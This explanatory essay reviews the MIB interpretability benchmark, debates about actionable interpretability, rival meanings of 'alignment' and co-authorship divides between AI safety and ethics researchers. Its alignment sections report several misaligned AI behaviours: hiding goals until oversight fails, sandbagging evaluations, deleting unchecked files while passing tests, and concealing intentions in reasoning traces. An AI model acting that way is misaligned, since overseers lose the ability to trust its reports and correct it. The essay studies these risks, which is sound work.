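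Here is an invented example of the name task. A model reads "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". In the paired input, Anna gives the book, so the right answer is "Tom". Let $m$ be the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom". The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the "empty circuit", with every component patched from the paired input. Say the whole model gives $m(N) = 3$. The fully patched model behaves as if it had read the other sentence, so $m(\varnothing) = -3$. If the model gives $m(C) = 1.5$ with only the circuit left intact, then

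$$f = \frac{1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75,$$

and the circuit preserves three quarters of the effect.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components push a model towards the wrong answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may favour "Anna" more strongly than the whole model does. If $m(C) = 4.5$, for instance, $f$ is 1.25. Whether that makes the circuit better depends on the researcher's aim. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the parts that help with a task and finding all the parts that affect it, so they defined a separate score for each.

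Both scores also take size into account, since a "circuit" that contains the entire model always has a faithfulness of 1. Let $C_k$ be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep at most a share $k$ of the model's connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

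A high CPR is good, and so is a low CMD. Averaging over sizes also means that a method can't win through a lucky choice of where to cut off the circuit. In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% and join the points with straight lines. With two invented methods and only four sizes, the calculation looks like this:

| | $k=0$ | $k=0.1$ | $k=0.5$ | $k=1$ | CPR | CMD |
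|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$, method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| $f$, method B | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 0.37 |

For method A, the CPR is $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.90$, where each term is the width of an interval times the average height of the curve over it. The CMD is calculated the same way from the curve's distances from 1, which are 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, giving $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1 + 0 = 0.10$. If $f$ never rises above 1, the CMD is 1 minus the CPR, so the two scores rank methods in the same order. Method B's half-sized circuit outperforms the model, so B ranks above A on CPR but below it on CMD.

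This also means that no set of circuits can have a CPR above 1 + CMD. But in the published results for the name task on GPT-2, one method has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. Those two figures must come from different circuits, so a method can lead on both scores without having found one circuit that does well on both.

### Attribution methods and sparse autoencoders

The most direct way to find the connections that matter is to patch them one at a time. This takes a separate run of the model for every connection, which is too slow for a large model. Attribution methods instead use gradients to estimate all the effects together. A refined version called EAP-IG-inputs, which averages the gradients over several steps between the two inputs, did best overall. On the name task with Qwen, its CMD (lower is better) was 0.02, compared with 0.72 for random circuits. It did less well on the hard science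 questions with Llama, where its CMD was 0.22, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

Oddly, patching each connection exactly did worse than estimating the result. On the name task, exact patching scored 0.02 with GPT-2 but 0.49 with Qwen. It may have done worse because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, as it was so slow. It also tests each connection alone, so it may misjudge connections that work together.

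The researchers knew the correct circuit for one model because they had trained it to use a circuit they specified in advance. On this model, they scored each method by the probability that it ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5. A method closely related to EAP-IG-inputs scored highest, at 0.81, while EAP-IG-inputs itself scored 0.71. A cruder attribution method, which had done clearly worse on nearly all the ordinary models, scored 0.78. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking. One artificial model isn't enough to decide which ranking of the methods is right, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat a high faithfulness score as proof that a method has found the right circuit.

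In the benchmark's other track, methods have to locate a particular intermediate result, which Mueller and colleagues call a causal variable. For example, people carry a 1 from the units to the tens when they add 38 and 14, but not when they add 21 and 15. If some part of a model's activations stores the carried 1, copying that part from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 42 instead of 52. A method's score is the percentage of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

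The methods differ in how they divide up an activation vector before copying part of it. Researchers can copy the whole vector, selected neurons (here, single numbers in the vector) or selected features from a sparse autoencoder. In distributed alignment search, they train the method to find whichever directions in the vector best fit the variable. These are the average scores across Llama's layers:

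| | Position of the right answer (colour questions) | Continent of a city | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole vector | 46 | 53 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search had an advantage because its training maximises the score that the benchmark uses. In all sixteen comparisons that Mueller and colleagues made across the two models with available autoencoders, autoencoder features averaged 1 to 14 points lower than plain neurons. This result is more surprising, because researchers built autoencoders on the belief that single neurons make poor units of explanation. The comparison was fair in one important respect, since the same procedure selected both the neurons and the features.

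Autoencoders seem to offer no advantage over plain neurons to someone who already knows which concepts to look for. This track tests only concepts that the researchers named beforehand, though, and a defender could reasonably reply that autoencoders are meant for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Mueller and colleagues limit their own conclusion to known variables. They also used ready-made autoencoders, so better ones might score higher.

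The low scores for the carried 1 are hard to interpret. With Gemma, every method scored at about chance. The model may store the 1 in a form these methods can't find, or it may add numbers without carrying.

### Four teams and ten methods

The BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop opened the benchmark to competitors. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two methods for locating variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

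A team from Munich combined existing methods, for example by averaging their scores for each connection. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that different methods may favour different parts of a model, so an average should be more reliable. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues noticed that a connection can seem helpful in one sample of the data and harmful in another, and they filtered out the unstable ones. Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from input to output instead of single connections. The table gives the CMD for each team's leading method, where 0 is a perfect score:

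| Model and task | Random circuits | EAP-IG-inputs | Combined methods | Unstable connections removed | Whole paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Qwen, names | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, colours | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | – |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 | – | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Llama, colours | 0.74 | 0.14 | – | 0.45 | – |

Nearly every entry did far better than random circuits, but so did the existing method, which left little room for improvement on the easier tasks. The gains were clearer on CPR. Combining methods raised it from 1.85 to 2.43 for the name task on GPT-2. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was the clear winner, because the best one depended on the score.

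Even these modest gains are uncertain. Mondorf and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the benchmark's figures for EAP-IG-inputs. They also list different scores for it on the public and private test sets, and the official report compares the entries' private scores with what appear to be the public scores for EAP-IG-inputs. On the private test set, the combined method and EAP-IG-inputs had the same average CMD, 0.03, but the combined method still led on CPR, with 1.83 against 1.59.

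In the variable track, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues extended distributed alignment search with non-linear functions. For Llama, scores rose from 75 to 84 for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 for its country, but the carried 1 was as hard to find as before. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can "find" a variable that isn't in the model, because it can learn the variable itself. Probes had the same problem, and researchers use control tasks to check for it. The shared task had no similar check, so the higher scores may partly reflect what the method learned during training.

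### What the low turnout shows

Only four teams entered the shared task, at a workshop that received 99 submissions that year. Two of the teams were from Munich, and eight of the nine people on Hirlimann's team were also on Mondorf's. Nikankin's team included Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who helped to organise the task, and four of its members had helped to create the benchmark. The Munich teams and Brunello's team came from outside the group that organised the task and created the benchmark. By comparison, a contest that Donoho describes, on finding groups of patients who respond differently to a drug, attracted more than 100 competitors and had a first prize of $30,000.

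The benchmark was only months old, and entering it took some work. Teams had to submit circuits for at least three combinations of model and task, giving either circuits of nine different sizes or a score for every connection in each case. Many left out the larger models, possibly because they lacked the computing power. Some researchers may also have preferred to use the benchmark in their own papers, where a new method could be the main result. The turnout therefore doesn't show that the benchmark is bad or unused. But although the organisers had supplied data, code and a score, they had not yet attracted the many competing teams that, in Donoho's account, turn these into rapid progress.

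More people had helped build the benchmark than had competed on it. It has 23 authors, including Belinkov and Sarah Wiegreffe from the NLP community. Iván Arcuschin and Rohan Gupta had grants from AI Safety Support, an organisation that funds safety research, and Neel Nanda gave advice early on. Funding came from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, and an OpenAI programme for safety research, as well as from the European Research Council and several academic fellowships. The benchmark is better evidence of cooperation between the two communities than a joint survey, because its authors had to agree on what counts as success.

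### Rerunning published results

A leaderboard compares methods on new tests but doesn't retest older findings. The organisers of BlackboxNLP wanted the 2026 replication track to encourage this retesting, because it is useful but hard to publish.

BlackboxNLP (2026) listed four kinds of contribution to its Reproducibility Challenge. Participants could compare a paper's method with stronger baselines, remove parts of the method to see which ones produce the result, try it on other models and tasks, or measure its success in another way, such as by testing whether it helps people.

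The organisers had specific worries drawn from both communities, and they cite LessWrong posts alongside papers from ACL conferences. One of the papers, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, has "dead salmons" in its title, a reference to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show activity in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues found that several popular interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, much as Zhang and Bowman had found for probes.

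Negative results are welcome under the rules, but the stated aim is to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity. This friendly framing may persuade more people to take part, including the original authors, but it could also make participants reluctant to say plainly that a published claim is wrong.

### Should a method have to be useful?

Most objections to MIB concern how far its results extend. Its circuit tasks all end in a short answer, and most of the questions follow templates, while people use language models to write whole documents and programs. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to circuit research generally, though they accept that simple tasks are useful for controlled experiments. Simple tasks are better for ruling out methods than for choosing the best one, because a method that can't beat random circuits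 on the name task is unlikely to explain how a model writes a program, but one that does well may still fail to explain it.

The models are small too. The largest has 8 billion parameters, and several methods were already too slow or needed too much memory to run on it. The defence for using small models is that university researchers can afford to run them, and that companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. EAP-IG-inputs worked well on models that differ in size by a factor of almost 70, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show that it would work on a model many times larger.

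When people compete for a score, they may raise it without improving what it is meant to measure. A private test set stops competitors from memorising the examples, but they can still exploit weaknesses in the measure. For example, a flexible method might score well by learning the variable itself rather than finding it in the model. More controls would help, as would more models with known circuits, where a method can score well only by finding the right answer.

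Orgad and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that researchers grade interpretability methods "on a curve" by comparing them only with one another. They call work actionable if what it reveals about a model helps someone decide or do something outside interpretability, such as correcting a fault, choosing training data or knowing when to distrust an answer. They rate actionability by how precisely a paper specifies the action and how well it tests whether the action works. On this view, researchers should compare a method for controlling a model with rewording the prompt or training the model a little more. AxBench, another 2025 benchmark, made that comparison and found that the simpler techniques often worked better.

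This criticism comes from inside the field. Four of the paper's authors, including Wiegreffe and Hadas Orgad, also worked on MIB, which the paper praises for making comparison possible. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar position, which they called "pragmatic" interpretability. Orgad and colleagues describe it as the view that researchers should start from a specific problem and measure progress on a stand-in task, rather than only trying to reverse engineer the model.

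David Bau, who also co-wrote MIB, defended curiosity that same year, arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will be useful. Induction heads support his argument. Anthropic's researchers studied them to understand how transformers work, and according to Orgad and colleagues, the findings later influenced the design of Mamba, a rival to the transformer. A reviewer in 2022 who demanded a tested application might have rejected the work. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory research is necessary and don't think every paper needs an immediate use. But they think researchers should at least keep track of what their findings make possible. This is evidently difficult even for those who try, since reviewers at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability marked more than a fifth of the submissions as not actionable enough.

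Usefulness can't replace faithfulness, though, because an intervention can work for reasons its inventors misunderstand. If a company stops its model from giving dangerous advice by changing a few activations, the change is useful even if nobody has explained it correctly, but the company needs a correct explanation to know whether the model will behave well in untested situations. Orgad and colleagues keep faithfulness among their criteria and would test it as MIB does, by intervening on the parts of the model identified in an explanation and checking that the model changes as predicted.

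## What researchers mean by "alignment"

Interpretability researchers who want to contribute to alignment need to know what alignment researchers are trying to achieve, and they will hear several answers. A company may call its model aligned because it follows instructions. Someone who studies discrimination may call the same model misaligned because it repeats stereotypes, and someone who fears that AI will escape human control may think it's too early to tell. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Švarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues that these people have different goals, and that progress on one can set back another.

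### How the word spread

Sociologists used the word in a similar sense long before AI researchers did. In 1976 Randall Stokes and John Hewitt wrote about "aligning actions", such as apologies and excuses, which people use when their behaviour departs from what their culture expects. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025) notes the resemblance but reports that a quick search found no sign that AI researchers had borrowed the term.

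In AI, the first people to use the word "alignment" were those who worried about machines far more capable than humans. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had previously used the term "friendly AI", which confused readers because it didn't mean an AI with a friendly manner. Jha and colleagues trace the newer term to writings from 2014 onwards, including a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, and the exact phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016. Academic and industry researchers adopted it over the next few years.

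*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a blog post by a safety researcher, attributes the next change to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate words into French, but it didn't follow instructions. To get a translation, a user had to list a few fruits with their French names, then add one more fruit and let the model continue the pattern. Further training produced models that did what users asked. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers described models without this training as "not aligned with their users", because such models could give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers.

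Many researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what people want. The original aim was to give a system the goal of doing what people want, so that people could safely hand over control. These aims differ, since a model with that goal will still fail at tasks it lacks the skills to do.

### Three ideals

"Aligned" describes a relation, so a definition has to specify what should be aligned and what it should be aligned with. Jha and colleagues find three main answers:

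| Ideal | What should be aligned | With what | A system is misaligned if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that researchers can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions | its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in use, including their social setting | An outside standard, such as fairness | its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends |
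| Takeover avoidance | What future, very capable systems aim for | Aims that don't lead to a takeover | it optimises for undesirable effects in the world |

If a video recommendation system increases clicks as its developers intended, it is aligned in the sense of task reliability. If it also makes viewers addicted or more polarised, it fails on social judiciousness. People concerned with takeover avoidance worry less about this system than about a future one that plans ahead. They argue that a system with almost any ambitious goal has reason to increase its power and, if people would object to the goal, to hide the goal until people can no longer interfere.

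Two researchers can therefore agree on what is good for society and still disagree about alignment. One may want to study the model by itself, while the other wants to include the company that runs it and the people who use it.

The categories are somewhat imprecise. A video recommender that optimises for addictive viewing is already "optimising for undesirable effects", although nobody would call that a takeover. Task reliability refers to developers' intentions, but OpenAI's 2022 complaint was about users' intentions, which may differ. Jha and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, and they mention proposals for humans and AI systems to adapt to each other as a possible further ideal.

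Under a definition based on social outcomes, later events can also change whether a system counts as having been aligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that invented the transformer in 2000. Judged by the knowledge and intentions of the time, the system would have been aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, it would count as misaligned under an outcome-based definition. Großmann would fix the target in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted. Researchers could then test for alignment before harm occurs, but somebody would still have to choose the target.

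### Does progress on one ideal set back another?

To show that these ideals conflict and don't merely differ, Jha and colleagues must show that some realistic changes to AI systems would advance one ideal while damaging another. They offer two arguments that such changes exist.

Their first argument is that these harms have different sources. Some harm comes from incompetence, as when face recognition software misidentifies darker-skinned people because its training data contained too few of them. A takeover would require a highly competent system with the wrong aims. Making systems more competent could therefore reduce harm from incompetence while increasing the risk of a takeover.

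Their main example is hallucination, where a language model presents something false as fact, such as a court case that never happened. A model that hallucinates less is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, which serves the first two ideals. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also understand its own situation better, including whether someone is testing it. If it had goals its developers would reject, it could use this knowledge to behave well during tests, or to "sandbag", which means doing badly on purpose when developers check for dangerous abilities.

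This worry assumes that reducing hallucination also improves the abilities a model would need for deception, which probably depends on the method. Giving a model more knowledge is different from training it to admit ignorance, although admitting ignorance may also require some self-knowledge. Jha and colleagues point out that two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated more than GPT-4.5 on the PersonQA test. If models built to reason well can hallucinate more, a low hallucination rate is a poor sign of how dangerous a model is. Fewer false statements might even make a model easier to supervise, because people could rely more on what it reports about its own work.

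Jha and colleagues leave some questions for future experiments, including how often the two effects occur together. Großmann cites them as showing that improving one notion of alignment can worsen another, but for hallucination they have shown only that this might happen.

The second argument is about how developers check a system. "Positive" alignment means that a system has the properties people want, and "negative" alignment means that it lacks the properties they don't want. Let $D(a)$ mean that the system performs act $a$, and $W(a)$ that its developers want it to. Over all possible acts $A$, the two requirements are

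$$\forall a \in A:\ D(a) \rightarrow W(a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall a \in A:\ \neg W(a) \rightarrow \neg D(a).$$

These are contrapositives, so they are logically equivalent. In practice, though, developers check for good behaviour on a limited set of tasks, while bad behaviour could occur anywhere. Suppose a coding assistant passes all 200 of its tests but also deletes a log file that nobody thought to check. Its test score improves, but the developers haven't measured the harm.

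The most convincing conflict between ideals is of this second type, and unlike the hallucination example, it has experimental support in existing models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can train a model so that this reasoning contains nothing objectionable. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that such training can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. The outputs then look better by the developer's measure, but someone worried about takeover loses evidence they need.

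### Could one ideal cover all three?

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that a single, broader ideal of alignment could include every concern. They reply that no ideal can unify the three if an intervention advances one and damages another, just as nothing can be both "red all over" and "green all over".

This reply is too strong. A system could do its tasks reliably, cause no social harm and have no interest in taking over, so the ideals are compatible even if some ways of pursuing them aren't. Interventions can also conflict and still share a goal. Heavier cars, for example, protect their passengers but endanger pedestrians, and road safety includes protecting both.

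Face recognition, another of the paper's examples, has the same structure. More diverse training data would reduce the software's racial bias, but it could also make the software a more effective tool for police who treat darker-skinned people unfairly. Both concerns fall under the single ideal of social judiciousness, so a conflict between interventions does not prove that they lack a common ideal.

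Another version of the objection is that people disagree only about values. Jha and colleagues answer that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must consider it implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. This is surely part of the explanation, but someone could take the danger seriously and still think that people AI is harming now have the stronger claim to help.

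A more modest objection is that conflicts exist but are rare. Jha and colleagues concede that some projects, such as filtering training data or having outsiders evaluate models, serve several ideals. They add that outside evaluators may still test for the wrong thing, such as whether a model can copy itself when the main concern is demographic bias. That is a good reason for evaluators to state their concern, but it doesn't show that the two tests conflict over anything except time and money. Jha and colleagues ask for positive arguments that the ideals mostly fit together. Their opponents could equally ask for a count of the conflicts, which nobody has made.

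They respond to the complaint that they present no data by saying that researchers must distinguish the ideals before measuring a trade-off between them. That is reasonable, and their question about hallucination and deception is now precise enough to test. Until someone tests it, their argument supports the claim that the ideals *can* compete, but doesn't establish how much this matters in practice.

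### Why a definition would help less than with "mechanistic"

Researchers who all use the word "alignment" may be pursuing different goals. The word "mechanistic" caused the opposite problem, because its four senses divided researchers who often did similar work. A common vocabulary could have helped them.

If everyone agreed to reserve "alignment" for avoiding AI takeover, researchers who study discrimination would choose another word for their work, but they would still disagree with others about what a company should fix first. Evidence could narrow their disagreement about how likely a takeover is, but neither evidence nor a definition can settle how to weigh present harm against a possible catastrophe.

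Clearer terms would at least stop people from thinking they agree when they don't. The European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent, but according to Jha and colleagues, its auditing provisions don't distinguish the three ideals. Officials who asked for an alignment audit could receive a study of demographic bias or a test of whether a model can copy itself.

Some researchers would keep the broad word and explain what its uses have in common. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a class of problems with the structure of what economists call principal-agent problems. A principal, such as a company's owner, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who may not serve the owner's interests. This could help researchers compare failures across very different systems, but they still have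 to decide in each case whether the principal is the developer, the user or the public.

The ambiguity may also last because it is useful to AI companies. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni write that the public associates "alignment" with moral harmony between AI and human values, while engineers often use it to mean training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A developer can benefit from the first meaning and fall back on the second when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues call this "strategic" even if nobody intends to mislead, because the effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

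*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* reaches a similar conclusion from the perspective of people who fear human extinction. It mainly objects that developers call a model aligned when it merely seems so to them, without good evidence that anyone could trust it. It finds that every common confusion about the word makes the situation look better than it is. Critics with such different concerns rarely agree, so the point deserves some weight. It suggests that some people have little reason to clear up the ambiguity, though the word's spread from one group to another is enough to explain how the ambiguity arose.

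### Separate tracks or a common field?

Most of the remedies Jha and colleagues propose are easy to accept. They ask authors to specify what they are aligning and with what, admit differences in method, explain the different meanings to policymakers, and use narrower terms where they can. Researchers studying whether a current model has undesirable preferences, for example, could call their subject "preference alignment". Readers could then judge the result without first deciding whether it is relevant to takeover.

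They also want researchers to separate broad policy aims from the properties they try to give a model. A policy aim alone doesn't determine which model to build. For instance, people who want to prevent "gradual disempowerment", in which humans slowly lose influence to AI, might train models to flatter users less and correct them more, so that people keep a realistic view of the world. Or they might oppose such training because it lets companies override what users believe.

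Jha and colleagues' most debatable proposal is for major conferences to create separate submission tracks for different kinds of alignment research, each with its own reviewers. An expert on demographic bias may be a poor judge of a study of deception, and citation data suggest that safety and ethics researchers already form separate communities. Separate tracks would make suitable reviewers easier to find, as the interpretability track does at NLP conferences. Jha and colleagues make the proposal cautiously because they don't want their three categories to become fixed.

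But separate reviewers would struggle to notice the conflicts that Jha and colleagues describe. A panel of specialists in task reliability could approve a method for making a model's reasoning look harmless without asking what the model had learned to hide. The two interpretability communities also overlooked each other's work, partly because they had separate venues. A conference could avoid some of these problems by matching most reviewers to a paper's stated goal and adding one from outside that area.

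*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues for integration. It proposes that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. The definition covers work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophe, but excludes research with other aims, such as how AI could enable new forms of political representation.

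Many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these researchers often work with narrower ones. Some treat AI safety as mainly about catastrophic risk from future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge these definitions by how well they explain what existing safety research has in common and how much they would help reduce harm. The broad definition does well on the first test. Language models can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text, so it would be odd to assign the two problems to different fields. Much technical safety research also uses current models and doesn't depend on any view about catastrophe.

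Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm is weaker. They compare a community that ranks projects only by how much harm each is likely to prevent with communities that automatically favour catastrophic risks or engineering methods. The first community does best almost by definition. Calling everything "safety" wouldn't make researchers rank projects that way, because they would still disagree about the probabilities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophic risk doesn't prevent more harm than other work, but someone who considers a takeover likely could adopt their definition and still put catastrophic risk first.

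The practical proposals don't depend on that argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Researchers who study AI deception would then read work on misinformation, and those who study toxic language would follow mechanistic interpretability. They could do this while still disagreeing about which harm matters most.

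## Who works with whom in AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics still mostly write papers separately, according to Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They describe a schism between AI safety, which has historically centred on catastrophic risk and technical guarantees, and AI ethics, which concentrates on fairness, accountability and present harm. Their data show a divide, but some of their most striking figures are weak evidence for it.

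### Counting joint papers

Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, NLP, and AI ethics or security. They searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "gender bias". The keywords picked up many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to check whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

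They labelled each paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list. A share of 1 means safety only, 0 means ethics only, and anything in between is mixed. They labelled each author the same way, adding up the keywords from all of that author's papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (45%) | 2,959 (46%) | 609 (9%) |
| All authors | 9,634 (47%) | 7,264 (35%) | 3,792 (18%) |
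| Authors of two or more papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) |

The main analysis covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written together. It measured homophily, the share of links that connect people in the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and Dev, Elif and Farid work on ethics. Ana, Ben and Chloe have all written with one another, which makes three links. Elif has written with Dev and with Farid, which makes two more. The sixth link is between Chloe and Dev, who have written together across the two groups. Five of the six links are within a group, so homophily is 5/6, or about 83%.

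We can also calculate this percentage for each group. Three of the four links that involve a safety researcher are within safety (75%), and two of the three that involve an ethics researcher are within ethics (67%). Both figures are lower than the overall 83% because the link between Chloe and Dev is included in both groups' figures but counted only once in the total.

The real network is very similar. Homophily, the share of co-author links that stay within a group, was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure would be about 50% if people in two groups of roughly equal size chose their co-authors without regard to group.

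Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking two papers if they shared an author. Homophily in this network was only 71.2%. One person who writes in both fields can create many links between them. For example, three safety papers and three ethics papers by the same author produce nine.

Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised homophily among the rest from 83.1% to 85.8%. Removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. The best-connected authors therefore account for a disproportionate share of the links between the fields.

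Roytburg and Miller draw a stronger conclusion from another measure. For each pair of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, they found the shortest chain of co-authors connecting the two. The top 5% of authors, about 228 people, lie on 88.1% of these chains. Their abstract instead attributes over 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the underlying result is about authors. To see how much of this was due to the divide between safety and ethics, they shuffled the two labels at random among the same authors. They also made networks in which each author had the same number of links but different co-authors.

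| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Shuffled links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, the top 5% still carry 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people connecting everybody else, which is a general feature of the network. Roytburg and Miller also write that when these people are removed, the connections between the fields collapse much faster than in the comparison networks. But their own figures show a smaller drop in the real network (37 points) than with shuffled labels (39) or shuffled links (59).

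Safety and ethics researchers are also closer than the word "schism" suggests. A chain of at most five links connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% within ethics. So two ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be connected this closely than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher. With shuffled labels, the figure for safety–ethics pairs would be 21.5%, so the two groups are still somewhat separate.

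### How the labels affect the result

Half of the authors in the network are mixed, and the homophily figures depend on how Roytburg and Miller counted them. They don't explain this, but we can infer that every link between the two fields involves a mixed author. A safety-only author has no ethics keywords in any paper, and an ethics-only author has no safety keywords. A paper they wrote together would therefore contain neither kind of keyword and would not be in the data.

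The percentages also show that the calculation used only two groups. A homophily of 73.5% for safety means 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety for every link between the groups. For ethics the number is 0.682/0.318 = 2.14. With no third group, overall homophily should be

$$\frac{2.77 + 2.14}{2.77 + 2.14 + 1} = 0.831,$$

which is exactly the published figure. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned the mixed authors to one side or the other, presumably according to which keywords were more common in their papers. They describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who focus exclusively on one field, but it includes many people who merely lean towards one.

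The method also makes co-authors look more alike than they are. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both people's labels. For someone with only two papers, that paper could be half the evidence for their label. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between labels and papers. A fairer test would label each person using only the papers written without the other. Measured homophily would probably be lower, though nobody has calculated by how much.

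A single ethics keyword is enough to make a safety researcher mixed, and people with more papers have more chances to use one. The 51% therefore does not mean that most researchers already work in both fields, either. Among authors with one paper, only 9% are mixed.

Some of the keywords are also very broad. The safety list includes "testing", so a study that tests a hiring system for gender bias could count as mixed. It also includes "interpretability", so a linguist who probes a model for grammar could count as a safety researcher. Random errors of this kind make the divide look smaller. Consistent differences in vocabulary make it look larger, because two teams that study the same problem under different names will appear to belong to different fields.

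Leaving out forums and preprints probably also makes the divide look smaller. It excludes safety researchers who publish only on forums, who are likely to have fewer ties to ethics researchers than those who go to academic conferences. The two ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of the papers, and the conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied 112.

Co-authorship can't show whether people read each other's work, which was the main complaint in interpretability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) provide better evidence in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Using a language model to read the full texts, they found that 75% of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety and 60% of the safety papers never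 referred to AI ethics. The papers came mostly from known venues and groups rather than a keyword search, so the result is independent support for a divide.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also rated how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged. This figure overstates the divide, because a paper could mention the other field and still be classed as disengaged, and some papers, such as a study of how a robot explores a room, have little reason to discuss AI ethics. Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion of their disagreements, 59 tried to connect the fields, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. These smaller counts are approximate, because people who checked 272 of the classifications showed only modest agreement with the model at first, though agreement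 improved after they read the model's explanations.

### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harm?

Some ethics researchers keep their distance from AI safety because they believe that talk of speculative disasters takes limited time, money and public attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Timnit Gebru, a prominent ethics researcher, has called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

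Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turned this into an explicit argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to the argument, talk of existential risk distracts from present harm because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

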